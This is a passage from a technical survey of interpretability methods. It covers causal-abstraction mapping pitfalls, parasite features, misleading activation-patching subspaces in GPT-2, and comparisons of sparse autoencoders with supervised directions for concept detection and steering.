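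Arad and colleagues warn that these gains need further checks, because a flexible enough map can find variables that the language model doesn't have. A method of this kind applies a reversible map φ to both activations, swaps some of the resulting numbers, and applies φ⁻¹ to return to the original space. For DAS, φ is a rotation, but if φ can be any reversible function, it may do part of the computation the researcher hopes to find in the model.

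A small circuit that Geiger and colleagues use for another purpose shows how. It has four binary inputs. B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, B₂ is 1 if the last two are equal, and the output is 1 if B₁ = B₂. A second circuit gives the same output for every input but never computes B₂. It computes D₁, which is the same as B₁, and computes the final answer D₂ directly from all four inputs. The output copies D₂, so D₁ has no effect on it.

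We can still define a B₂ for this circuit that is 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise. The definition is reversible, since D₁ and B₂ together determine D₂. Suppose D₁ and D₂ are both 1, so B₂ is 1. Setting B₁ to 0 while holding B₂ at 1 means setting both D₁ and D₂ to 0. The output changes to 0, as in the original circuit, but only because the map put a new answer into D₂.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map φ is unrestricted, nearly any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output. It also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can, and that the network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps.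 Then φ can work like a lookup table. Each activation identifies its input, so φ can send every swap to an activation that produces the required answer.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one experiment, they used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The variable was whether the two names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights at every size, even though these models can't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible map was almost perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

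One reply is to test the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed, as we would expect of something close to a lookup table. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that generalization and prediction are the best way to approach questions about which maps to allow. But new inputs of the same kind aren't always a strict enough test. In another experiment, on a small network for comparing vectors, non-linear maps reached over 80% on unseen inputs even when the network had random weights.

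Researchers can also allow only linear maps. This excludes the lookup table, but it assumes that models store variables along directions, which is part of what the test was supposed to establish. In the experiment on names, linear maps followed the model's own performance more closely, so Sutter and colleagues are inclined to think the model does store its variables this way, but they say they can't justify this formally. Researchers can check a map by training the same map on a model with random weights and seeing how much lower it scores. For the competition entries, this check would show whether the gains on city attributes come from Llama or from the map. The MLP may be less of a concern than its flexibility suggests, because Hirlimann and colleagues used it only during training.

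### A linear map that finds a false carry

Restricting φ to linear maps is not enough. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B using a map only slightly more flexible than DAS's. The map rotates the activation, then applies an invertible linear map to just two of the resulting coordinates. Further tests suggest that the model doesn't use this variable.

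The extra step matters because it separates reading from writing. In DAS with one direction r, the intervention measures the difference between the two activations along r and makes the change along r too. A general linear map allows

h = b + p qᵀ(c − b)

where q is the direction it reads and p the direction it writes. The only condition is that qᵀp = 1. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 on sums with a carry and −1 on sums without, but has no effect on the answer. The second coordinate is 0 on both, and lowering it reduces the answer by 10. Let q = (1, 0.5) and p = (0, 2), so that qᵀp = 1. With b = (1, 0) and c = (−1, 0), the intervention gives

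h = (1, 0) + (0, 2) × (−2) = (1, −4)

The answer falls by 10, as it would if the model had lost a carry. But the intervention leaves the first coordinate unchanged and changes the second, which was the same on both inputs. Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output, even if the model never connects the two.

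The plane they found in Llama has this structure. Sums with and without a carry separate along one diagonal, while moving along the other raises or lowers the answer by 10. When they removed the whole plane, Llama still answered 98.8% of the additions correctly, compared with 99.1% both normally and on average after removing random planes. If Llama relied on this plane for its carry, removing it should have caused errors in many of the sums that need one. Language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the ablation isn't conclusive. But the same distinction between sums could also be used to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which has nothing to do with carrying.

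They also trained a map in Pythia-1B to make the verb plural when the subject is a woman and singular when it is a man, as in "The woman next to the counter are". English has no such rule and the model doesn't follow one, yet swapping the subject's gender through the map changed the number of the verb. When they trained the same kind of map on actual subject-verb number agreement, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects was no longer perpendicular to the direction that changed the verb.

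A high IIA therefore needs support from other evidence, such as an ablation or a check that the directions for reading and writing coincide. Ordinary DAS passes the second check automatically, but it can still mislead, because a single direction halfway between the two in the example would also read one and write partly to the other. Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can produce parasite features under stricter conditions, and Makelov and colleagues had already reported misleading results from patching subspaces.

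## Names in a sentence: supervised dictionaries and misleading subspaces in GPT-2

GPT-2 small's completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" is one of the best-understood computations in a language model. MIB used this task to compare DAS with neurons and PCA but left out SAEs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compared SAEs on this task with a dictionary built using knowledge of the task. In earlier work on the same sentences, they had shown that DAS can find a direction that changes the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

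The right answer is "Mary", the recipient, and the wrong one is "John", the repeated name. Wang and colleagues had traced the answer to 26 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice. S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) then write a signal about the repeated name at the last token. This signal contains the name itself and, more importantly, whether it came first or second in the opening clause. Name mover heads in layers 9 to 11 read the signal, shift attention away from the repeated name, and copy the other name to the output. GPT-2 small answers correctly about 91% of the time, and the recipient's logit is on average 3.3 higher than the repeated name's.

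Researchers call this the indirect object task. It is a good test because the circuit shows which facts the model uses and where. Earlier comparisons used concepts that people find natural, such as a city's country and continent, but a model may not represent these separately.

### A dictionary built from known attributes

Makelov and colleagues described each prompt by three attributes: the recipient, the repeated name, and the order in which the two names first appear. They assumed that the activation a of an attention head is roughly a sum of one vector for each attribute:

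a ≈ ā + u_recipient + u_repeated + u_order

Here ā is the average activation over all prompts. The vector for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation over prompts where Mary is the recipient, minus ā. For example, if ā = (2, 1) and the average for Mary is (3, 1), her vector is (1, 0). If the average for Anna is (0, 1), her vector is (−2, 0). To change the recipient from Mary to Anna, a researcher subtracts Mary's vector and adds Anna's, which turns an activation of (2.6, 3.1) into (−0.4, 3.1).

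This dictionary needs labels but no gradient training. It assumes that each attribute value always contributes the same vector, whereas an SAE feature can vary in strength. Simple averages work here because the three attributes vary independently in the prompts. For correlated attributes, the researchers recommend fitting all the vectors together by least squares.

The choice of attributes matters. When the prompts were described by the first, second and third name in the sentence instead, the dictionary approximated the model poorly. The better attributes also revealed something new about the circuit: one name mover head, head 0 in layer 10, turns its attention away from both names and chooses between them using only their order.

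### Approximation, control and interpretation

The approximation test has two parts. The first replaces the activations of a group of heads with their reconstructions and measures how much of the 3.3 logit difference remains. The second removes the reconstruction, leaving only the average activation and the reconstruction error. If the dictionary has captured everything relevant, the logit difference should fall as far as it does when the average replaces the whole activation. For example, if using the average alone lowers the difference from 3.3 to 0.3, and keeping the error as well leaves it at 0.9, the score is 1 − (0.9 − 0.3)/(3.3 − 0.3) = 0.8.

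The control test changes one attribute inside the model and checks whether the next token matches the one the model gives after a perfect edit. The perfect edit replaces the activation with the one from a prompt that differs only in that attribute.

An SAE may be useful for control even if its features don't match the three attributes. For example, it might represent a name with several features, each shared by a few other names. Makelov and colleagues think their SAEs did something like this, so they used a greedy search to choose up to k features to remove or add, bringing the activation as close as possible to the target. With k = 2, the search can exchange one feature for another, as the supervised edit does.

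This freedom creates a loophole. A dictionary with about 100,000 features could have one for every combination of recipient, repeated name and order. Exchanging one feature would then make every edit succeed without separating the attributes at all. To detect this, the researchers gave each active feature a weight,

wᵢ = fᵢdᵢ · (x̂ − b) / ‖x̂ − b‖²

where x̂ is the reconstruction and b is the decoder's constant vector. The weights of the active features add up to 1. An edit that removes a feature with a weight of 0.3 leaves most of the reconstruction in place, while an edit in the loophole dictionary removes a weight of 1.

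In the interpretation test, the researchers choose the features by their labels. They score how well a feature matches a label, such as "the recipient is Mary", by its F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of prompts activating the feature that fit the label, and recall is the share of prompts fitting the label that activate the feature. They then repeat the edits using the features with the highest F1 scores. If the labels describe what the features do, these edits should work too. However, F1 heavily penalizes low recall, so a feature that fires only for Mary, but on just 2% of her prompts, scores about 0.04.

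### SAEs trained on the task and on general text

The supervised dictionary passed all three tests. Standard ReLU SAEs trained on the task's prompts approximated the model well but were much worse at control. Gated and TopK SAEs trained on the same prompts came close to the supervised dictionary, especially when the search could pick any features. TopK did best, with three active features per activation. An SAE with random, frozen decoder directions did much worse, so the learned directions mattered.

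The SAEs trained on OpenWebText, a collection of general web text, did poorly on approximation and worse on control, although many of their features had clear labels. But these were standard SAEs with 8,192 features, and between 20% and 90% of the features in each were dead or almost never fired. The gated and TopK designs were trained only on task prompts, and the best setting, three active features, matched the known number of attributes. The good results therefore don't show that an SAE trained without knowledge of the task would do as well.

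A smaller experiment by Makelov and colleagues came closer to testing this. They trained TopK SAEs on the same children's stories used to train a 33-million-parameter model. Their prompts named an animal and a sport that a child loved, and ended with "really loved both". Exchanging up to eight SAE features to change the animal or the sport didn't match the effect of a supervised edit. But on the task of continuing "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year, exchanging two features of an SAE trained on that task gave the same next token as a perfect edit 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit.

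### One attribute hidden, another split

The SAEs failed in two ways on the queries of head 0 in layer 10, the vectors that determine where the head attends. In one failure, called occlusion, the SAEs mostly lacked features for the repeated name, even though the queries contain both names and removing either one changes the logit difference by about 0.5. In the best setting, the SAEs had a matching feature (F1 of at least 0.5) for 81% to 85% of the recipients but only 5% to 10% of the repeated names.

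The recipient vectors are slightly longer than those for the repeated names, and this seems to be part of the cause. When Makelov and colleagues subtracted part of the recipient vectors from the activations and retrained the SAEs, they found more features for repeated names, and the number rose as they subtracted more.

The L1 penalty can make a small difference in vector length important. Adding a feature for a vector of length L that is orthogonal to the others lowers the SAE's loss by at most (L − λ/2)². With λ = 1.6, this maximum is 0.16 for a length of 1.2 and 0.04 for a length of 1. A vector only 20% longer can therefore lower the loss by four times as much, although both vectors may be equally important in the language model's computation.

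The order of the names has only two values, so one or two features should be enough to represent it. The SAEs often used ten or more, each active on a small set of prompts with little overlap and no clear meaning. Training with other random seeds or data produced similar features more often than expected by chance, so the splitting doesn't come only from fitting noise in one training run. Makelov and colleagues reproduced the splitting in a toy model with two round clouds of points. Even with unlimited data, an SAE with many suitably chosen features had a lower loss than one with a single feature for each cloud. The extra features presumably help by reconstructing some of the scatter within each cloud.

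The values of weekdays and months lie around a circle, which explains why an SAE would split them into several features. In over-splitting, an SAE can divide even a simple yes-or-no attribute into many features, each of which a researcher might mistake for a separate concept.

### A direction that opens an unused pathway

Supervision causes a different problem for causal subspaces. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a patch can make a model behave as if a concept had changed, even when the patch alters nothing the model uses to represent that concept.

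Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first, h₁, is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but nothing later in the model reads it. The second, h₂, affects the output but is 0 on every ordinary input. The source activation is (1, 0) and the base is (−1, 0). To patch along v = (1, 1)/√2, we measure the difference between them along v, which is 2/√2 = √2, and add that much of v to the base:

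(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The output changes because h₂ is now 1, a value it never takes naturally. Patching h₂ alone changes nothing, because it is 0 in both activations. Patching h₁ alone or both numbers completely gives (1, 0), which has no effect on the output. Patching along v works only because it adds half of the difference in h₁ to h₂. The parasite features later found in Llama also combine a direction that tracks a concept with one that steers the output.

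Makelov and colleagues looked for a misleading subspace in GPT-2 small's MLP layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the task. The layer's second matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. They used DAS to find two directions that changed the order of the names, one in the neuron activity and one in the residual stream after the layer. They then split each direction into a part that can affect later computation and a part that can't. Every direction in the residual stream can affect at least one later head, so for that direction they counted only effects on the three main name movers.

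In the table, "preference lost" is the average fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its original value. A value above 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average. "Flipped" is the share of prompts on which the wrong name becomes the top prediction.

| Location | What the patch copies | Preference lost (%) | Flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | Everything | −8 | 0.0 |
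| MLP neurons | DAS direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP neurons | Its readable part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Residual stream | Everything | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Residual stream | DAS direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual stream | Its readable part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

In the MLP layer, copying activations along the DAS direction removed almost half of the preference for the right name, while copying all the neurons' activations slightly strengthened it. Most of the direction's effect disappeared without its unreadable part. As in the example, the readable part varied much less between the two name orders than the unreadable part. The DAS direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. The S-inhibition heads write to it, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other.

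In perhaps the most telling test, the researchers replaced the MLP layer's weights with random matrices. They could still find a direction among the neurons that changed the model's answer, and its effect was even stronger than before. Such a direction can't be evidence of anything the layer has learned. The researchers expect similar directions in any MLP layer that lies between two parts of a circuit that communicate through the residual stream.

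The same problem can affect fact editing. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions in MLP layers that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, although patching the whole layer had almost no effect. They also showed that ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing an MLP layer's second matrix, does nearly the same thing as intervening along one direction in layers 20 to 35. This helps explain Hase and colleagues' earlier finding that ROME can change a fact by editing layers that don't seem to store it.

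### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accepted most of the measurements but rejected the word "illusion". Activations normally vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction may have a large component along them. They argue that a test that removes this component will reject good explanations.

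Wu and colleagues use a toy network from the original paper as their example. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The input clearly passes through h₃. Patching h₃ from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. But the readable part of the direction (0, 0, 1) is only (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patched with this part, the output reached just 1.8, so the obviously correct direction failed the test.

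The result depends on leaving the readable part shorter than 1. Makelov and colleagues define the check as patching along the line that this part spans, which means rescaling it to length 1. The patched activation is then (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so h₃ passes. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because the output depends on only one direction of the hidden numbers and the readable parts of both therefore lie on the same line. The check can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network, whichever scaling we use. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP layer has 768 outputs.

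Wu and colleagues also argued that the search for an MLP direction had found almost nothing, because the direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions. A large percentage fall in the logit difference can leave the prediction unchanged if the difference was already small. But GPT-2 usually gives the right name a much higher logit than the wrong one, and circuits often spread a signal over several parts. A single direction that removes nearly half of the logit difference would be an important finding if the model really used it.

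They made a stronger objection to the factual experiment, which trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. DAS might therefore have learned only to return the source's answer. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which tested on new names, objects and sentence templates.

Both teams found that a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 carries the order of the names and that the MLP layer contributes very little. In the reply's DAS experiments, the last token's activation carried the order with an interchange accuracy of about 11% before layer 8 and 69% after it, and most of the gain came from the attention heads. The teams still disagree about what the MLP direction means. The layer might contain two directions that both carry the order but cancel each other out. In the two-number example, patching along (1, −1)/√2 gives (0, −1), exactly the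 opposite effect of patching along v. Copying the whole activation can't rule out such a pair. Makelov and colleagues thought it unlikely that strong signals would often cancel so exactly, and the random-weight result supports their view.

### Larger models and the training objective

Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond MLP layers and beyond GPT-2. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared DAS with patching the whole activation in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They proved that if we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction.

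If Δ is the difference between the source and base activations and w is the output gradient, the largest effect that any one direction can have on a pair of inputs is approximately

½(w · Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖)

In the two-number example, if the output equals h₂, then Δ = (2, 0) and w = (0, 1). The whole activation has an effect of w · Δ = 0, while the best direction, the misleading (1, 1)/√2, has an effect of ½(0 + 2) = 1. Training that keeps rewarding a larger effect will therefore find the misleading direction.

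The excess can occur without an unused pathway. If Δ, the direction that varies with the concept, and w, the direction that affects the output, are 60 degrees apart, the best direction lies halfway between them and so has 1.5 times the effect of the whole activation.

Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested this on the last token's activation after the final layer, where copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the input. With its usual cross-entropy loss, DAS exceeded this effect on almost all tasks. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, it changed the log odds of "terrible" over "great" three times as much as switching the review did. Training DAS to match the effect of changing the input, instead of maximizing the probability of the new answer, removed most of the excess in all fourteen models. But many directions can have the right effect, so matching it doesn't prove that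 the model uses a particular direction.

They also tested positions inside the six smallest models, which have up to a billion parameters. DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole activation at most of these positions, including some where the full copy had no significant effect. The extra effect came mostly from changes in later attention weights. These tests used the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had recommended as a safer place for DAS, so applying DAS there doesn't remove the problem.

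The task with Mary and John is partly an exception. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used twenty names, even the best single direction after the final layer had a smaller effect than the whole activation in every model, probably because one direction can't represent so many answers. The order of the names has only two values, and there a single direction can again have a larger effect than the whole activation. In GPT-2 small, the direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful removed 140.7% of the preference, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream. The direction they took from the gradient of the name movers' attention, without training it to change the answer, removed 111.5%.

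## Detecting and steering concepts: SAEs against supervised directions

A patch meant to change the order of two names either produces the one correct result or fails, but people who want to control a language model often have looser aims, such as getting it to bring up baseball or noticing that a prompt asks for something harmful. One direction could serve both purposes, since the activation's component along it would show whether the concept is present, and adding the direction would make the model write about the concept. An SAE supplies thousands of candidate directions without labels, and Templeton and colleagues had used one such direction to steer Claude 3 Sonnet toward the Golden Gate Bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE features with directions computed from small labeled datasets. The best directions from labeled data did better than the SAE features,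 and asking the model to mention the concept did better still.

### How AxBench scores a method

Wu and colleagues tested the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at two layers each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogs SAE features, using its automatic labels for Gemma Scope features. Each concept therefore had an SAE feature that should represent it.

For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 positive examples by working the concept into replies to instructions. The negative examples were 72 ordinary answers by the Gemma model to other instructions. The detection test used about 72 further passages per concept. Some of these used a related word in the wrong sense, such as a dental bridge when the concept was bridges over rivers. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a random passage with the concept ranks above a random passage without it, so guessing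 gives 0.5.

For steering, the model answered ten instructions at each of 14 strengths. Five instructions served to choose the best strength for each concept, and the other five supplied the score. A language model acting as judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The steering score is their harmonic mean:

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

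The overall score also runs from 0 to 2, and it is zero if the concept, instruction or fluency score is zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses the same scoring and includes some examples. Steered with an alcohol feature, Gemma translated "good evening" as "Bonsoir" and then warned against heavy drinking. This answer scored 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, giving 1.5 overall. Steered with a China feature, Gemma answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a tour of Beijing. That answer scored zero overall because it ignored the instruction.

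### Difference of means and ReFT-r1

The simplest supervised direction is the difference of means:

w = (average h with the concept) − (average h without it)

Once w is rescaled to length 1, a token's detection score is h · w, and steering adds a multiple of w. PCA takes the first principal component of the positive examples. This direction need not correspond to the concept, and including the negative examples made no significant difference. A linear probe is a classifier trained to tell positive tokens from negative ones, and its weights are the direction. For an SAE, the feature's encoder weights are used to detect the concept, and its decoder direction is used to steer.

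ReFT-r1 (rank-one representation finetuning), which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction w for both jobs. Each token i in a passage gets a detection score

aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ · w)

The average of the k highest scores, m, then sets how strongly to add the direction at every token:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + m w

Training adjusts w to minimize

−Σₜ log P(yₜ | earlier tokens) + λ Σ aᵢ

where y is an answer containing the concept, P is the model's probability with the changed activations, and the second sum covers only tokens outside the top k. The first term rewards directions that make such answers more likely. The second pushes the remaining scores toward zero, so that w responds to few tokens. If the scores are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and k = 2, then m = 4, every token receives 4w, and the penalty is λ × 1.

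Each cell in the table gives the result for the earlier layer first (layers 10 and 20 for the 2B model, 20 and 31 for the 9B model). "SAE, chosen with labels" uses the feature that best detects the concept in the training examples, whatever its automatic label. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) finetunes the model by training a small addition to its weights. The word-count classifier's only input is which words a passage contains. For detection, "prompting" means asking a language model whether the concept is present.

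| Method | Detection: 2B | Detection: 9B | Steering: 2B | Steering: 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.910 / 0.921 | 0.940 / 0.943 | 0.698 / 0.731 | 1.075 / 1.072 |
| LoRA | – | – | 0.637 / 0.641 | 0.602 / 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.952 / 0.965 | 0.966 / 0.869 | 0.633 / 0.509 | 0.630 / 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.948 / 0.946 | 0.955 / 0.921 | 0.297 / 0.178 | 0.322 / 0.158 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 / 0.946 | 0.933 / 0.942 | 0.095 / 0.091 | 0.108 / 0.099 |
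| SAE | 0.735 / 0.755 | 0.631 / 0.659 | 0.177 / 0.151 | 0.191 / 0.140 |
| SAE, chosen with labels | 0.924 / 0.911 | 0.924 / 0.907 | 0.166 / 0.132 | 0.186 / 0.143 |
| PCA | 0.714 / 0.712 | 0.559 / 0.622 | 0.107 / 0.083 | 0.128 / 0.104 |
| Word counts | 0.909 / 0.931 | 0.904 / 0.912 | – | – |

The difference of means beats SAE features at both detecting and steering concepts, though its lead in steering is small at the later layers. It beat the SAE feature on about 59% of concepts, counting ties as half. PCA does worse than SAEs in every comparison. Supervision doesn't guarantee good steering, since the linear probe steers worse than the unsupervised SAE feature.

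The detection scores provide little evidence about the models' internal units, because a classifier with no access to those internals does almost as well as the best direction. The concepts must therefore be identifiable from the vocabulary of the generated passages. Using labels to choose SAE features also closes most of the gap in detection, but it makes steering slightly worse on average.

A direction can detect a concept well but steer it poorly. For example, let an activation be h = (c + n, n), where c is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and n is something unrelated that varies a lot. A probe can learn the direction (1, −1), because h₁ − h₂ is exactly c. Adding (1, −1) to the activation raises c by 2 but also lowers n by 1. The difference of means is (1, 0), which raises c without changing n. Haufe and colleagues described this distinction in 2014 for models that decode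 brain recordings. This distinction may explain the probe's low steering scores, although Wu and colleagues didn't test it.

### Choosing features by what they cause

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs did poorly partly because of the automatic labels, which tend to describe single tokens rather than more abstract ideas. Such labels can also miss what a feature does to the output, as the ablation studies showed. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) therefore chose features by their effects on the output.

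For each feature, they applied the logit lens to its decoder direction and kept the 20 tokens it should promote most. The feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. To get the output score, they strongly amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and looked at the listed token that the model then ranked highest. If this token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, its weighted probability is

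(1 − r/V) p

The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises this quantity. Computing it takes one or two forward passes and no labeled examples.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Few features scored high on both. High input scores were typical of early layers, and high output scores were typical of late ones.

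On AxBench with Gemma 2 9B, SAE features had an average steering score of 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised these averages to 0.546 and 0.470. ReFT-r1 had scored 0.630 and 0.401 in the original study, so the selected features look competitive.

But this comparison favours SAEs in two ways. First, Arad and colleagues used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a different sample of instructions, and even without selection their SAE scores were well above the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. Their paper describes the improvement as two- to threefold, but within its own experiment selection multiplied the score by 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at the other. Second, the higher averages cover only the features that passed selection, while ReFT-r1 had to steer toward all 500 concepts. The result shows that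 an SAE contains some features that steer well and that a test that takes little compute can find them, but it doesn't help with concepts whose features failed the test.

### Labeling features with human tags

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, on subjects from cooking to law. A feature counted as predicting a tag, such as "baseball", if it was active on more than a certain share of the tokens in a post. They scored these predictions against the real tags with a version of the F1 score that corrects for how common each tag is. With their settings, for a tag on 1% of posts, each false alarm counted about ten times as much as a miss. They dropped rare tags and any features with low output scores, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs for each forum.

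With Gemma 2 9B, features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but worse than prompting. On the concept score alone, they nearly matched prompting, so the tags describe what the features cause. Dropping the output-score requirement made only a modest difference, which is more surprising because the remaining steps rely entirely on correlations between features and tags. The method also worked at a layer that Jørgensen and Hansen hadn't used to tune it, but they couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

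The comparison with LoRA is loose because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's scores from AxBench and didn't train it on the new concepts. They did rerun prompting, which scored higher with the tags than with the automatic labels, perhaps because a topic like baseball is easier to work into an answer. LoRA might have improved too. They also kept only the 50 best matches from each forum, so the result doesn't show how often an SAE has a good feature for a concept chosen in advance.

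Using tags also means that the SAE method no longer works entirely without labels, although training the dictionary still requires none and one collection of posts can label many features. But a researcher with posts tagged "baseball" can get a baseball direction without an SAE by subtracting the average activation on other posts from the average on the tagged ones. To justify using an SAE, its features need to outperform directions computed from the same posts, and Jørgensen and Hansen didn't test this. AxBench made a similar comparison using SAE features chosen with labels, and the difference of means and ReFT-r1 both outperformed them. However, it chose those features only by how well they detected the concept.

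Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, report results more favorable to SAEs. They built every steering vector from the same contrasting examples of wanted and unwanted behavior. For the SAE vectors in the table, they chose the features whose average values differed most between the two sets and summed their decoder directions, weighted by those averages. The table gives success rates in percent, with Llama 2 7B first and Gemma 2 2B second. In the "knowledge conflicts" task, the prompt contradicts what the model has learned.

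| Method | Knowledge conflicts | Positive or negative sentiment | Less toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.1 / 41.1 | 38.2 / 38.5 | 62.8 / 62.5 |
| Difference of means | 63.6 / 60.3 | 45.0 / 42.5 | 67.9 / 70.8 |
| Linear probe | 65.4 / 42.4 | 47.6 / 44.8 | 71.4 / 63.5 |
| SAE features | 68.5 / 58.5 | 59.7 / 46.9 | 80.8 / 73.8 |
| SAE features with neighbors | 68.6 / 59.7 | 62.7 / 47.5 | 85.3 / 73.8 |

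The SAE vectors are clearly better on Llama 2, but on Gemma the advantage is small and disappears on knowledge conflicts. Liu and colleagues didn't include ReFT-r1 in the comparison. Their vectors also combine many features, between 100 and 1,500 in the experiments on selection. An SAE used this way works as a filter on labeled data, and the resulting vector is no easier to interpret than any other direction.

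Even with labels, ranking features by such statistics is unreliable. Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from those ranked 51 to 150. Some of these sets of 100 steered better than the top 100 features. One reason may be feature splitting, which can spread a concept across several similar features with very different ranks. The last row of the table shows the effect of adding features whose directions resemble those of the top-ranked ones.

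### Does a more readable SAE steer better?

If people choose SAEs for their readable features, it matters whether readability predicts steering performance. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 3B, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured readability with a detection test like the one used to compare transcoders with SAEs, and steering by running AxBench on 100 features from each SAE.

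They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the more readable SAE steers better in every pair and 0 if it does so in half of them. The correlation was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42, so the more readable SAE steered better in roughly 65% of pairs. The relationship was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 with about 50 active features per token, and was absent or slightly negative for SAEs with 520 or more.

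Wang and colleagues then selected the features that, when amplified, most changed the probability of the model's most likely next token, in either direction. They measured the change in the probability's negative logarithm. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, this measure falls from 1.61 to 0.69, a change of −0.92. The table gives average steering scores.

| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
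|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

These figures support Arad and colleagues' main point, since the output score raised the average by 71% to 80% under the same judge. The new criterion improved on it by 13% to 41%. (The abstract gives an average of 52.5%, which these scores don't yield.)

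After this selection, the correlation between readability and steering fell to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that readability is a poor guide to the features that matter most for control. The drop may be partly noise, because the researchers kept the best steering score among several groups of features for each SAE, which favors groups that did well by luck. The confidence intervals before and after selection also overlap. The correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether a readable feature steers better than an unreadable one in the same SAE.

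### Sparse features as classifiers

SAEs seemed well suited to detecting concepts, which doesn't require changing the model. A classifier that reads a few meaningful features might need less data and learn fewer spurious correlations than one that reads the whole activation. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They ran the main experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the central ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

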